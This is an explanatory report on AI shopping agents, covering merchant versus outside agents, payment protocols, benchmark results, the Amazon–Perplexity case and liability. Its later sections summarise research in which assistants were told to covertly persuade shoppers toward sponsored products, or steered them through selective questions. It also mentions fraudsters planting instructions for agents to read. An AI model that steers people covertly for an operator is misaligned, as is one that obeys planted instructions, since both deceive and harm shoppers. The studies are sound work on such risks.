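Besides preparing its data, a shop has to test its agent. Shazal and Koen recommend 50 to 100 test cases for each thing a shopper might do, so a shop whose agent handles search, carts, returns and refills needs 200 to 400. They want the tests to cover successes, refusals, and both tidy and long, confused conversations. If the agent remembers that a customer has a nut allergy, the shop is holding sensitive personal data, and should let the customer see, correct and delete it. The shop also needs software to enforce its limits, because a written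 instruction to the model can fail. For example, a limit of four tickets per person has to hold even if a customer keeps asking for more.

Running costs can also favour large shops. The model rereads its instructions at every step, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the usual price for text it reads from a temporary store, or cache. Storing text costs about 25% more than normal, and the stored text expires after five minutes by default. Shazal and Koen report that the best shopping agents read 90–99% of their text from the cache. At 90%, the bill for input is roughly a fifth of what it would be without caching. Frequent conversations keep a busy shop's instructions in the cache, but a shop with one conversation an hour pays to store them again each time, so its cost per conversation is higher, although its total bill will be small.

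The reply is that kits and platforms take over much of this work. Zomato's engineering manager said Anthropic's kit would save new teams "weeks of trial and error". Shopify is building a version that connects to its merchants' stores, and Wix has run a pilot designed for small businesses. If these companies do the engineering once for all their merchants, a small shop may only have to correct its catalogue and switch on an agent. PYMNTS also reported that small firms can change their product data and operations faster, which could narrow the gap. That is plausible for a shop with 200 products and one decision-maker, but PYMNTS presents it as a possibility and gives no figures showing that it has happened.

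No source gives the full cost of an agent for a small merchant, so the shop in this example is invented. PYMNTS found that 68% of merchants expect agents to bring in at least 5% of digital sales within two years. For a shop that sells €500,000 a year online, 5% is €25,000. If the shop keeps 40% of that after paying for the goods, it has €10,000 a year to cover the agent, and a few weeks of a contractor's time could use up most of it. The benefit may be smaller, since some of those customers would have bought anyway and others will come through outside agents. On these numbers, a custom agent makes little sense for the shop, but one included in its Shopify subscription might make sense.

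Anthropic reports more encouraging results, saying that shopping agents built on Claude have brought carts up to 35% larger and shoppers 60% more likely to buy. Its launch page attributes the results to "retailers", but The Paypers' *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers* traced them to a single retail partner. Taken at face value, the two figures together would more than double revenue per shopper (1.6 × 1.35 = 2.16). The agent may have some effect, but people who ask a shop's assistant about tents are probably more likely to want one than people who leave after ten seconds. Without a comparison of similar shoppers with and without the agent, a small merchant shouldn't budget for anything like that increase.

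### What Nuvei is selling

Nuvei Agentic, the planned service behind the advice, has two parts. One, the Protocol Compatibility Layer, translates between agent protocols, the shared formats that agents use to exchange order and payment information. Nuvei counts five families of protocols, none of them dominant. A merchant that wanted to accept payments from every agent would otherwise need a separate connection for each protocol. With the layer, the merchant connects once to Nuvei, which converts whatever format an agent uses.

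The other part is Know Your Agent, which Nuvei named after "know your customer", financial companies' identity checks on their customers. The service is meant to register each agent and give it credentials, check the shopper's mandate before any payment, score the agent's past behaviour and keep a record for disputes. An agent new to Nuvei would presumably have no score, and Nuvei hasn't explained how it would treat such an agent.

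Both parts are most useful with outside agents. A merchant that runs only its own agent can choose one protocol and has little need for a service that identifies whose agent it is dealing with, though it would still need to check and record mandates. Nuvei acknowledges in its guide that its merchants expect to meet their own agents first, and says this order "shapes everything Nuvei is building". The order also makes commercial sense for Nuvei. Merchants who build agents now need someone to process the payments, and if they connect to Nuvei for that, it will be the easy choice when they need translation and identity checks later.

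Nuvei's promises about control are harder to reconcile. Its product site describes a neutral layer that merchants control, and says they keep the customer relationship and remain the merchant of record, the business legally named as the seller. But its article on Know Your Agent places the control point of commerce in the layer that verifies agents and routes their payments: "Whoever operates that layer operates agentic commerce." The article argues that this layer belongs with payment companies, which include Nuvei. A merchant that followed Nuvei's advice could therefore avoid depending on ChatGPT but depend on its payment company instead.

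Competition would reduce that risk. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect also accepts payments through several agent protocols, so merchants have at least one alternative for translating between protocols. A merchant can follow Sinha's advice without buying Nuvei's service, and would be wise to ask any supplier how easily it could move its mandates and agent records to another one.

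## The case for serving outside agents, restricting them or waiting

Retailers disagree about how much access to give outside agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October that the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases and that Amazon blocks them. Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, sells through Google's AI tools but doesn't let agents use its own checkout. Few merchants are ready for agents of any kind, so most are in effect waiting.

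### Serving the agents shoppers already use

Supporters of serving outside agents point out that shoppers already use them. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week, many of whom research products there. PYMNTS estimates that 61 million Americans start their shopping research with AI. It describes taking part as "becoming unavoidable" for merchants in *Mastercard* (2026), an interview with Gaurang Shah of Mastercard, which, like Nuvei, benefits if merchants move quickly.

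A shop's own agent also can't compare shops. A shopper who wants a white shirt for under €60 can ask ChatGPT to look at twenty sellers, but the Kings and Priests agent can offer only what the company sells, and the company has no reason to let it mention a competitor's shirt at €45. Visa describes "multi-merchant buys", in which an agent books travel, a hotel and an event together, which a single merchant's agent couldn't easily do.

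The audience figures reflect research more than buying. PYMNTS also found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's website, although Amazon blocks outside agents. Many shoppers evidently take the AI's advice and then buy the product themselves. For now, a merchant gains more from having ChatGPT recommend its products than from accepting ChatGPT's payments, and preparing for recommendations costs less.

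### What a merchant needs

Outside agents need the same complete, up-to-date catalogue data as a merchant's own agent. Nuvei's *OpenAI tried to checkout. It almost did it* (2026) also recommends descriptions in ordinary language and valid GTINs, the numbers behind barcodes. With a GTIN, an agent can tell that two shops sell the same shirt and compare their prices, which helps shoppers more than it helps the more expensive shop.

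The merchant also needs to tell a shopper's agent from a malicious bot. Shops have spent years blocking automated visitors because some copy prices or test stolen cards. According to FX News Group, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets legitimate agents prove their identity using HTTP Message Signatures, a public standard for signing web requests.

The agent's developer creates a pair of linked digital keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. When the agent requests a page, its software uses the secret key to compute a signature from parts of the request, such as the shop's web address and the time. The shop checks the signature against the published key. If a thief alters the signed parts or sends a copy to a different shop, the check fails. An expiry time limits how long a stolen copy stays useful.

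A shop can use a valid signature to confirm whose agent is visiting, but not whether the agent understood the shopper or chose well. It can learn very little from a missing signature, since the visitor could be a person or an agent whose developer wants to hide it. The protocol therefore helps a shop admit agents it trusts but is much less useful for keeping the others out.

Agents and merchants also need a shared format for orders and payments. Four protocols come up most often:

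| Protocol | Who made it | What it does | Buying a €60 shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic, 2024 | Connects AI models to outside tools and data | The agent searches the shop's catalogue |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe, 2025 | Carries an order and its payment between an agent and a merchant's checkout | The agent sends the order, the shop returns the total, and the agent sends a payment token |
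| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google and partners, 2026 | Covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to after-sales service | The agent finds the shirt, fills the cart, checks out and later tracks the parcel |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google and partners, 2025 | Records the shopper's permission in a form that others can verify | The shopper signs a mandate for one white shirt at up to €60 |

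ACP and UCP are the closest rivals, because both cover checkout. MCP and AP2 do narrower jobs, and a merchant could use either alongside a checkout protocol. Nuvei lists itself, Visa and Mastercard among UCP's developers. It wrote in April that Shopify was working on both ACP and UCP as a hedge. Alipay and Alibaba have another protocol for China's large all-purpose apps. A small shop on Shopify can leave the choice of protocol to Shopify, but a merchant with its own software may have to build several connections or pay for a translation layer like Nuvei's.

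### OpenAI's checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, its feature for buying inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, with Stripe handling the payments. By January, according to Nuvei, the press had confirmed that OpenAI charged merchants 4% of each sale, compared with 8–15% at Amazon. On the €60 shirt, the merchant would pay OpenAI €2.40, or Amazon €4.80 to €9.

OpenAI withdrew the feature in March 2026. A spokesperson said that it was "transitioning to apps, where purchases can occur more seamlessly", referring to merchants' own services inside ChatGPT. At about the same time, OpenAI introduced a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).

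The spokesperson's explanation leaves open why the feature failed. Nuvei blames the difficulty of payments, arguing that an agent needs live stock and prices, verifiable consent, fraud checks designed for agents, and a way to handle tax and disputes across countries, and that no platform had all four. Nuvei sells services that address several of these needs. Its article cites Forrester data showing that only 8% of people familiar with Instant Checkout had used it to buy something. Nuvei takes this as a sign that the payment technology was missing, but weak demand would explain it just as well.

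OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The wallet works through "dots", OpenAI's personal AI agents. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the shopper adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network then issues a tokenized credential with its own card number, security code and expiry date.

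So far, only adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States with an eligible American card can use the wallet, and they must approve every purchase. OpenAI expects that shoppers will eventually set limits and let the agent buy within them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes the wallet as though it already works that way.

The main change for merchants is that the wallet takes much less work to support. Instant Checkout required each merchant or its platform to connect to OpenAI's system, but a shop can accept the wallet's token through its existing checkout. OpenAI says the shop must make sure it isn't accidentally blocking agents and that its fraud checks recognise their purchases. It has published a playbook that covers this and product feeds. According to Constantin, CNBC reported that OpenAI takes no cut "for now", but the earlier 4% fee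 is a reason not to assume this will last.

OpenAI also promises that shops will keep their customer relationships and control over prices, delivery and returns, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). That answers part of Nuvei's objection to relying on outside agents. But ChatGPT still influences which shops a shopper considers, and a shop's control over its prices and returns policy only matters for shoppers who reach it.

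### Restricting outside agents, as Amazon does

Amazon says outside agents should identify themselves and shops are entitled to refuse them. In September it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon said Muse did not identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, copied account data and bypassed Amazon's personalised recommendations. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods".

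Amazon made similar complaints about Comet, a web browser with a built-in shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. According to Courthouse News, Amazon claimed that Perplexity passes the agent off as a person using Google Chrome, and that criminals could hijack it to reach customers' private data.

The complaint about identity is hard to dismiss, because a shop can't apply any policy, even a welcoming one, to agents it can't recognise. The complaint about personalisation is weaker, since some shoppers may use an outside agent because they don't want Amazon choosing what they see.

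Amazon's critics see a commercial motive. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to hold back competitors, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. In a brief supporting Perplexity, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others argued that competition suffers if website owners can police the tools people use to visit their sites. Wahba cites an estimate by the consultancy Kearney that Amazon's own shopping assistant supported $12 billion in extra sales last year. Protecting those sales would give Amazon a reason to restrict outside agents apart from its security concerns, which may still be valid.

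Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the appeals court threw out the order. The federal hacking law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and the judges held that the shopper accesses Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's agent as a tool. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and requests pages as any browser does. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The judges decided that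 this exchange did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, the day after it began blocking Muse, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. As of late September, Perplexity had won on the temporary ban, but the lawsuit was still going.

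The ruling does not give agents a right to shop anywhere. Amazon can still set terms of use and try to enforce them, and it can block agents technically, as it did with Muse. The judges considered an agent that works through the shopper's own browser, and courts could decide differently about one that visits shops from its developer's servers.

Other companies restrict agents too. United Airlines said in November that it would stop them from booking tickets, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan also block them, Constantin reported. Many customers will go directly to these large companies, but a small clothes shop can't count on that. If it turns ChatGPT's agent away, the agent can buy a similar shirt from another shop, and the first shop may never learn that it lost a sale.

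### Waiting, and the 2026 holiday season

Merchants can cite Instant Checkout as a reason to wait. A shop that connected to it in the autumn of 2025 had to change its plans within six months, and a shop that did nothing lost very few sales. The protocols are still competing, so shops that connect to other services could also have to change their plans.

Even people who sell agent payments describe the market as very young. In PYMNTS's *Adyen on Agentic Commerce* (2026), Karan Katyal, who runs agentic commerce at the payments company Adyen, rated the market's progress in June at 0.5 on a scale from zero to five and expected it to reach 1.5 a year later. Katyal has an interest in promoting the market, which makes his low score more believable. PYMNTS lists unreconciled protocols, fraud, liability and poor catalogues as the obstacles, and a merchant can fix only the last of these alone.

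The holiday season so far supports caution about agents that pay, but less caution about AI as a source of customers. Wahba predicted "more dress rehearsal than debut", and cited a Bain & Company analysis in which AI assistants made up less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told financial analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of sales, though he wanted Target to be at the forefront of any change.

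Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) gives the best early figures. On Cyber Monday, 30 November, American retail sites got 91% more visits from AI services than a year earlier. These visitors were 72% more likely to buy than visitors from sources such as social media, email and paid search, up from 17% in 2025. They brought in 103% more revenue per visit, up from 35%. People who have already researched a product in ChatGPT are probably closer to buying when they arrive, so the AI may not have caused the whole difference.

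Adobe also reports that AI visits rose 1,373% over two years, which implies growth of about 670% in the first year and 91% in the second. Revenue from these visits grew faster than their number. If other visitors spent about the same per visit as last year, AI-referred revenue nearly tripled (1.91 × 2.03 ÷ 1.35 = 2.87).

If AI services sent 1% of visits, the top of Bain's range, and each visit was worth about twice as much as an ordinary one, they still produced only about 2% of Cyber Monday's sales, or roughly $310 million. This estimate is rough because Bain and Adobe measure traffic differently.

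Adobe's figures cover people who reached a shop by clicking a link. They don't show how many purchases agents completed, and there seems to be no public count of those for the season. A merchant could reasonably decide to improve how its products appear in AI answers now and leave agent payments until later.

Postponing every step is harder to defend, because shoppers with ChatGPT Wallet can send agents to a shop whether or not it has prepared. OpenAI warns that some sites will block these agents unintentionally. If a merchant does nothing, its existing security settings determine whether outside agents get in. Checking those settings takes little work compared with adopting a protocol.

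### Where these answers fit with Nuvei's

Nuvei wants merchants to start with their own agents and add outside ones later, so it disagrees with supporters of outside agents mainly about the order. Visa offers merchants a single connection that provides both tools for building an assistant and a way to let other companies' agents shop on the site. Walmart already uses both kinds of agent. PYMNTS reports that when a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. Nuvei's Ben Gal proposed a similar arrangement, in which public agents bring in customers and merchants' agents handle the sale.

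Amazon's policy of developing its own agent while keeping others out matches the first step of Nuvei's plan. Nuvei expects merchants to let outside agents in later, but Amazon has less need to do so.

Nuvei has not always advised merchants to put their own agents first. In its April article on Instant Checkout, it told merchants to clean up their catalogues, then test their payment systems with automated traffic, then prepare to verify shoppers' consent. These steps did not include running an agent of their own, so a merchant that followed them would have been preparing mainly for agents like ChatGPT, although Ben Gal had been recommending merchants' own agents since February.

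Once a merchant's catalogue is in order, running its own agent and serving outside agents draw on the same budget. To run its own agent, the merchant has to pay for testing, safeguards and maintenance, and also bring shoppers to it. To serve outside agents, it has to supply product feeds to several platforms, adjust its fraud checks and perhaps support a protocol or two. ChatGPT Wallet has made serving outside agents cheaper, at least for shops that can take its payments through their existing checkout.

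The invented shop with €10,000 a year to spend on agents could hardly justify a custom one, so it would make sense to reverse Nuvei's order and prepare for outside agents first. The shop could pay for a product feed and a check of its security settings and still have most of the money left. A large retailer can afford to serve outside agents and build its own, but the same few payment and fraud specialists may have to work on both.

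## Whether a merchant's own agent would choose products more reliably

A shop that can afford to prepare for only one kind of agent would want to know whether its own agent or ChatGPT picks the right product more often. No one appears to have published that comparison. The closest evidence is the Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark, but none of the models Visa tested was a merchant's own agent. The results bear on Sinha's advice only indirectly, because they do not show how much a merchant could improve a model, or make it worse, by building an agent on it.

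### How Visa tested the models

Visa gave 22 models from 12 developers three attempts at each of 15 tasks. In *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, Roberts (2026) mentions only three products (a television, a laptop and a hair appliance), so the tasks may be variations on those rather than 15 kinds of goods. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement in the task and then make the right decision, which was sometimes to buy nothing. Visa included the first condition to rule out lucky guesses.

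In one television task, the shopper says that a relative has recommended a brand and that they have a membership with an outside supplier. They don't volunteer their budget, their need for HDR10+ (a picture format) to show family videos, or what they need for gaming. Roberts also lists Dolby Vision, a rival picture format, and a 30-day return window. The agent has to ask about these things. Asking what the shopper will watch might bring out the family videos, but few people would mention returns unless the agent raised the subject.

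Under this strict rule, an agent that buys the relative's brand at once fails even if the television meets every need. An agent also fails if it finds out everything except the return window, even if the shop accepts returns for 60 days. A real shopper would be content in both cases, so the pass rate probably understates how often people would end up with a suitable television.

The test was also easier than real shopping because the shopper, according to Roberts, was an AI agent with a fixed list of needs. A person may not know what they need, or may lose patience after several questions. Researchers are still studying whether an AI can stand in for a customer. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examined this by recording people's clicks and typing as they shopped with Rufus, Amazon's assistant.

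### What the models got right and wrong

Roberts identifies the two joint winners as a version of Google's Gemini 4, apparently the one called Argon, and a version of Meta's Muse. A Claude model came third with 76%, and OpenAI's best came sixth with 64%. Neither Roberts nor Visa's announcement names the worst model. A week later, 蘇 (2026), in *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, reported slightly lower figures from the benchmark's launch in Taiwan:

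| Result | Visa, 5 November | 蘇, 12 November |
|---|---|---|
| All runs passed | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| Best score by a model | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Worst score by a model | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Five models that uncovered the most needs | 70.2% | 68% |
| Five models that uncovered the fewest needs | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| Five most expensive models | 67.1% | 65% |
| Five cheapest models | 50.2% | 50% |
| Tasks passed on all three attempts | 34.2% | 33% |
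| Failed runs that ended in a purchase | 54% | 53% |

The design implies 990 runs (22 × 15 × 3), or 45 for each model. The two overall pass rates therefore differ by only about six runs, perhaps because Visa regraded a few. The calculations below use the 5 November figures.

With 45 runs per model, small differences in rank mean little. The winners passed 37 runs and the third-placed Claude model passed 34. Even if the runs were independent, a model that passed 37 could have a true pass rate from about 69% to 91%. The gap between the winners and the worst model, which passed 13, is far too large to be luck.

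About 424 runs failed, and 54% of those, or roughly 229, ended in a purchase, which is 23% of all runs. Not all 229 purchases were of the wrong product, because Visa also counts cases in which the agent bought without learning everything it should have. Some runs ended with no purchase, so the share of purchases with one of these faults is higher than 23%. It would be 29% if every successful run had ended in a purchase, and higher if some successful runs were correct refusals, as they may have been.

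The other 46% of failures, about 195 runs, ended without a purchase. A shop would lose some sales this way, but the shopper would have nothing to return. How a merchant should weigh the two kinds of failure depends partly on who pays for a wrong purchase.

### How consistent the models were

Visa reported that models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. That figure would be about 19% (0.572³ = 0.187) if every attempt had the same 57.2% chance of success, and 57.2% if each model always passed or always failed a given task. A model's successes therefore tend to cluster on particular tasks, but it is not fully dependable even on those.

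Differences in quality between models explain only part of the clustering. Even if every model had scored either 82.2% or 28.9%, in proportions that matched the actual average, they would have passed all three attempts only about 31% of the time. Some tasks must also have been harder than others for the same model.

Visa says that models often failed tasks they had already passed, but it doesn't give a rate in its announcement. The published figures suggest that a model that passes a task once will pass it again 71% to 77% of the time, assuming its chance of passing that task stays the same between attempts. A shop whose agent succeeds once should still expect it to fail about one in four times when it repeats the task.

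A merchant with a narrow range of products can test each common request twenty times and let its agent buy only for the requests it gets right nearly every time. A shirt shop might find that its agent handles "a white shirt in medium" very well but "something for my brother's wedding" badly, and could send shoppers with requests like the second to a person. ChatGPT's developers can't run these tests for every product in every shop.

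Two Visa executives have described the difficulty differently. In September, Forestell (2026) wrote that the problem was "not a question of AI model capabilities" and that AI could already find products quite well. Two months later, Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts that "we're not there yet from a trust or technology perspective". Both statements can be true if models are good at finding products but worse at learning which one a person needs. The benchmark mostly tests the second ability.

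Visa found that even the five models that were best at uncovering needs failed about 30% of their runs. Its finding that models which uncovered more needs passed more often is less informative, because a model can't pass without uncovering all of them.

### Whether better data would help

A merchant knows things about its products that an outside agent has to work out from web pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which proposes a way to test merchants rather than agents, points out that when an agent fails on a live website, the cause may be the agent or something the site blocked or left out. A merchant's own agent can read the catalogue directly and so avoid failures caused by the site.

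*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) is a set of 192 simulated situations for personal agents. In 46% of them, the deciding fact appears only on a product's details page, so an agent that chooses from the list of results can't tell which options qualify.

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far direct access helps. The researchers, who work for the online marketplace Shopee, tested seven models on 662 tasks using real Amazon products and reviews. The agents used software tools to search the catalogue, read product details and reviews, look up the shopper's profile and ask questions. This is closer to the position of a merchant's own agent than browsing a website would be. Each task had about ten requirements. Some were in the shopper's request, some were in the profile, and some the shopper revealed only when asked the right question.

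Even with this access, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 57.1% of tasks right, and the worst got 19.5%. These models are older than the leaders in Visa's test, so current ones would presumably do better. The tasks were also demanding, since missing a single requirement usually meant failing the task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 met 81% of the individual requirements but got only 47% of the tasks right.

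Du and colleagues' results on reviews are more encouraging for merchants. The models least often met requirements that depended on customers' opinions, such as whether a wireless charger works with the phone lying down. The researchers examined 104 failures in which the agent had found some review text for the product it recommended, and that text contained the evidence it needed in only 28. The main problem was finding the right reviews rather than understanding them. A merchant could prevent some of these failures by organising its reviews by topic in advance.

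### Purchase history and the right questions

A shop may know that a customer wears a medium and returned the last slim-fit shirt, while ChatGPT has this information only if the customer provides it. The Shopee results suggest that the merchant's advantage may be smaller than it looks. Du and colleagues found that almost every model read the shopper's profile but that many then failed to act on it. GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements in the shopper's request but only 69.8% of those in the profile.

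A real purchase history is harder to interpret than the clearly stated preferences in the profiles, because it includes gifts, mistakes and clothes that no longer fit. *SovereignPA-Bench* tests for this problem with a version of each situation in which an old note in the agent's memory contradicts what the user now wants. An agent given five years of orders will probably misread some of them, so a merchant would be wise to have it confirm the size before buying.

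The merchant may have a bigger advantage in knowing what to ask. In Du and colleagues' test, average accuracy was 51.8% when the shopper implied at most one requirement instead of stating it, and 27.2% when the shopper implied three or more. Adding stated requirements had no such effect. A shirt shop's staff know that size, fit, fabric, price and delivery date settle most purchases, so the shop can have its agent ask about all five, whereas ChatGPT has to work out the right questions for every kind of product.

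GPT-5.4 asked the shopper a question in every task, almost always near the start, but models that asked early did no better on hidden requirements than those that searched first and asked late. An agent also has to ask the right questions, and a shop's knowledge of its own products could help with that.

### The same models, with different settings

A merchant that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic gets roughly the strengths and weaknesses that Visa measured. The five most expensive models Visa tested passed 67.1% of runs, and the five cheapest passed 50.2%. A merchant that picks a cheaper model to save money may therefore get an agent that chooses products less reliably than the one its customers have on their phones.

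Those customers may not be using the best models either. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the AI answers above search results) without logging in. Gemini defaulted to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. A merchant that pays for a stronger model could have an advantage over the free version of Gemini, but not necessarily over a paid one.

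Using the same developer's model doesn't guarantee the same advice. The researchers sent each question to the ChatGPT website and, a fraction of a second later, to the version that OpenAI sells to software developers. On average, the two answers shared only 12% of the websites they displayed as sources. For Gemini, the overlap was 14.8%. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between any two answers, and the ChatGPT website didn't show which model it was using. Still, a merchant can't assume that its agent will behave like ChatGPT because both run on OpenAI's technology, so it has to test the agent itself.

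### The seller's reason to steer

The main argument against trusting a merchant's agent to choose well is that the merchant profits from the choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much an agent's operator can influence what people pick. In two experiments, 2,012 regular readers of e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

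When an ordinary search engine moved sponsored books towards the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When an AI assistant displayed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to take the sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. All five models they tested had similar effects.

Warnings did little to help. When the researchers told people in advance that the assistant would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one. In another version, they told the assistant to hide what it was doing. The share of people who chose a promoted book fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% noticed any bias.

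The experiment shows that merchants could steer shoppers in this way and that their customers would mostly not notice, but it doesn't show that merchants actually do it. Putting certain products first had little effect. Most of the influence came from an explicit instruction to persuade, which a merchant that wants to be fair can leave out. A shop that tells its agent to "increase sales" and leaves the method to the model is a harder case.

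Shoppers may also be unusually easy to steer when they are choosing e-books. Most readers would enjoy many different books, so an assistant can change their choice without making them much worse off. A shopper who needs a television that works with a particular console has a stronger reason to refuse a substitute.

An agent can also steer shoppers through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a platform that asks only about the features on which its favoured product does well. Suppose a shop earns most on an organic cotton shirt. Its agent asks whether the shopper cares about organic cotton, she honestly says yes, and it recommends that shirt. It never asks whether she minds ironing, which matters more to her, so the shirt fits her answer but is wrong for her. The idea was tested on simulated shoppers, so the test doesn't show how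 often this happens in practice. In the test, neutral questions worked well, and adding a more elaborate mathematical safeguard helped little.

A scoring rule like Visa's would catch this, because an agent that never asks about ironing has failed to uncover a requirement. Merchants who want to show that their agents are fair could publish results from such a test.

Outside agents have commercial interests too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI extended advertising in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August, and that ads are most likely to appear when people ask what to buy. An advertiser can pay OpenAI to promote one shirt over another, but ChatGPT can still recommend a shirt from any shop, while a merchant's own agent has no reason to recommend other shops' shirts.

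A merchant's incentive to sell matters most when the right answer is to buy nothing. A single shop will lack a suitable product more often than the whole market will, so its agent should decline more often than ChatGPT does. But the shop has less incentive to let it decline. In Visa's television task, the shopper mentions a membership with another supplier. If that membership gave them a better price or warranty, a good adviser would say so, but a shop's agent that did this would be sending a customer away.

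Shoppers can counter steering by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that such a request removed the effect in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A shopper could ask a shop's agent to list every white shirt under €60 in a table. This would make it harder for the agent to hide the cheaper ones, but the table still wouldn't include shirts from other shops.

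### Tests of retailers' own assistants

Independent tests of retailers' assistants are rare. The most relevant result is an incidental finding in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which examined whether Amazon's Rufus served people worse because of the dialect they wrote in. The researchers typed their questions into Amazon's app by hand. They asked each question only once because Rufus consistently gave the same response to the same question.

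The outside services were less consistent. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of their 117 questions three times, the recommended products often changed. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, some answers included a "best" product and others did not.

The comparison is weak evidence that a retailer's assistant is more consistent. The two studies were more than a year apart, and the Rufus researchers asked many of their questions on a particular product's page, where answers have less room to vary. Consistency is also partly a design choice, because a company can store an answer and reuse it even if it is wrong.

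The evidence suggests that a merchant's agent would make fewer mistakes about product details, prices and stock. It might also ask better questions if the shop's staff choose them, but there is little sign that it would reason better from the answers. It is also probably less likely to tell a shopper to buy nothing or go elsewhere. The merchant's agent may well do better for the shirt, where the choice is simple and the details matter, but a shopper has more reason to start with an outside agent for a television, where there are dozens of sellers and many technical requirements.

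A large retailer could test this by giving the same simulated shoppers to its own agent and to an outside one. If the true pass rates were 57% and 67%, it would need about 370 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fair test would include shoppers for whom the retailer sells nothing suitable, and someone outside the company should do the scoring.

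## Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

The unclear liability that PYMNTS highlighted in Sinha's interview covers several problems, because an agent can buy the wrong thing for different reasons and the reason often decides who pays. Suppose a shopper who wears a medium receives a €120 jacket in large. The agent may have:

- exceeded its mandate, by ordering a large when she had specified medium
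- misread a vague request, such as "a jacket with room for a jumper"
- relied on wrong merchant data, such as a catalogue that listed the large as a medium
- worked for a fraudster, who had taken over her account or planted false instructions where the agent would read them

Usually the shopper can send the jacket back. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets online shoppers cancel a purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, with exceptions such as made-to-order goods. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the shopper normally pays the return postage. These rules apply regardless of who ran the agent or why it chose a large. American federal law has no general equivalent for online purchases, so an American shopper depends more on the shop's returns policy.

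Liability matters more when the shop refuses a refund, the return deadline has passed, or the shopper goes straight to her bank. The bank may then start a chargeback, which takes the card payment back from the merchant through its acquirer. If the merchant loses the dispute, it forfeits the disputed amount and a fee, according to Shopify's *Responding to chargebacks and inquiries*. It may not get the jacket back either, so it is usually better off accepting a return than fighting a chargeback.

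### Whether the shopper authorised the payment

Under payment law, the question is whether the shopper authorised the payment, which is narrower than whether she wanted the jacket. The answer depends on where she lives and, in the United States, on the type of card she used.

| Rules | When a payment is unauthorised | What the shopper can do about an authorised payment for the wrong jacket |
|---|---|---|
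| US debit cards: Regulation E | Someone without actual authority made it, and she got no benefit | Regulation E gives her no right to dispute the goods, but her card network's rules may |
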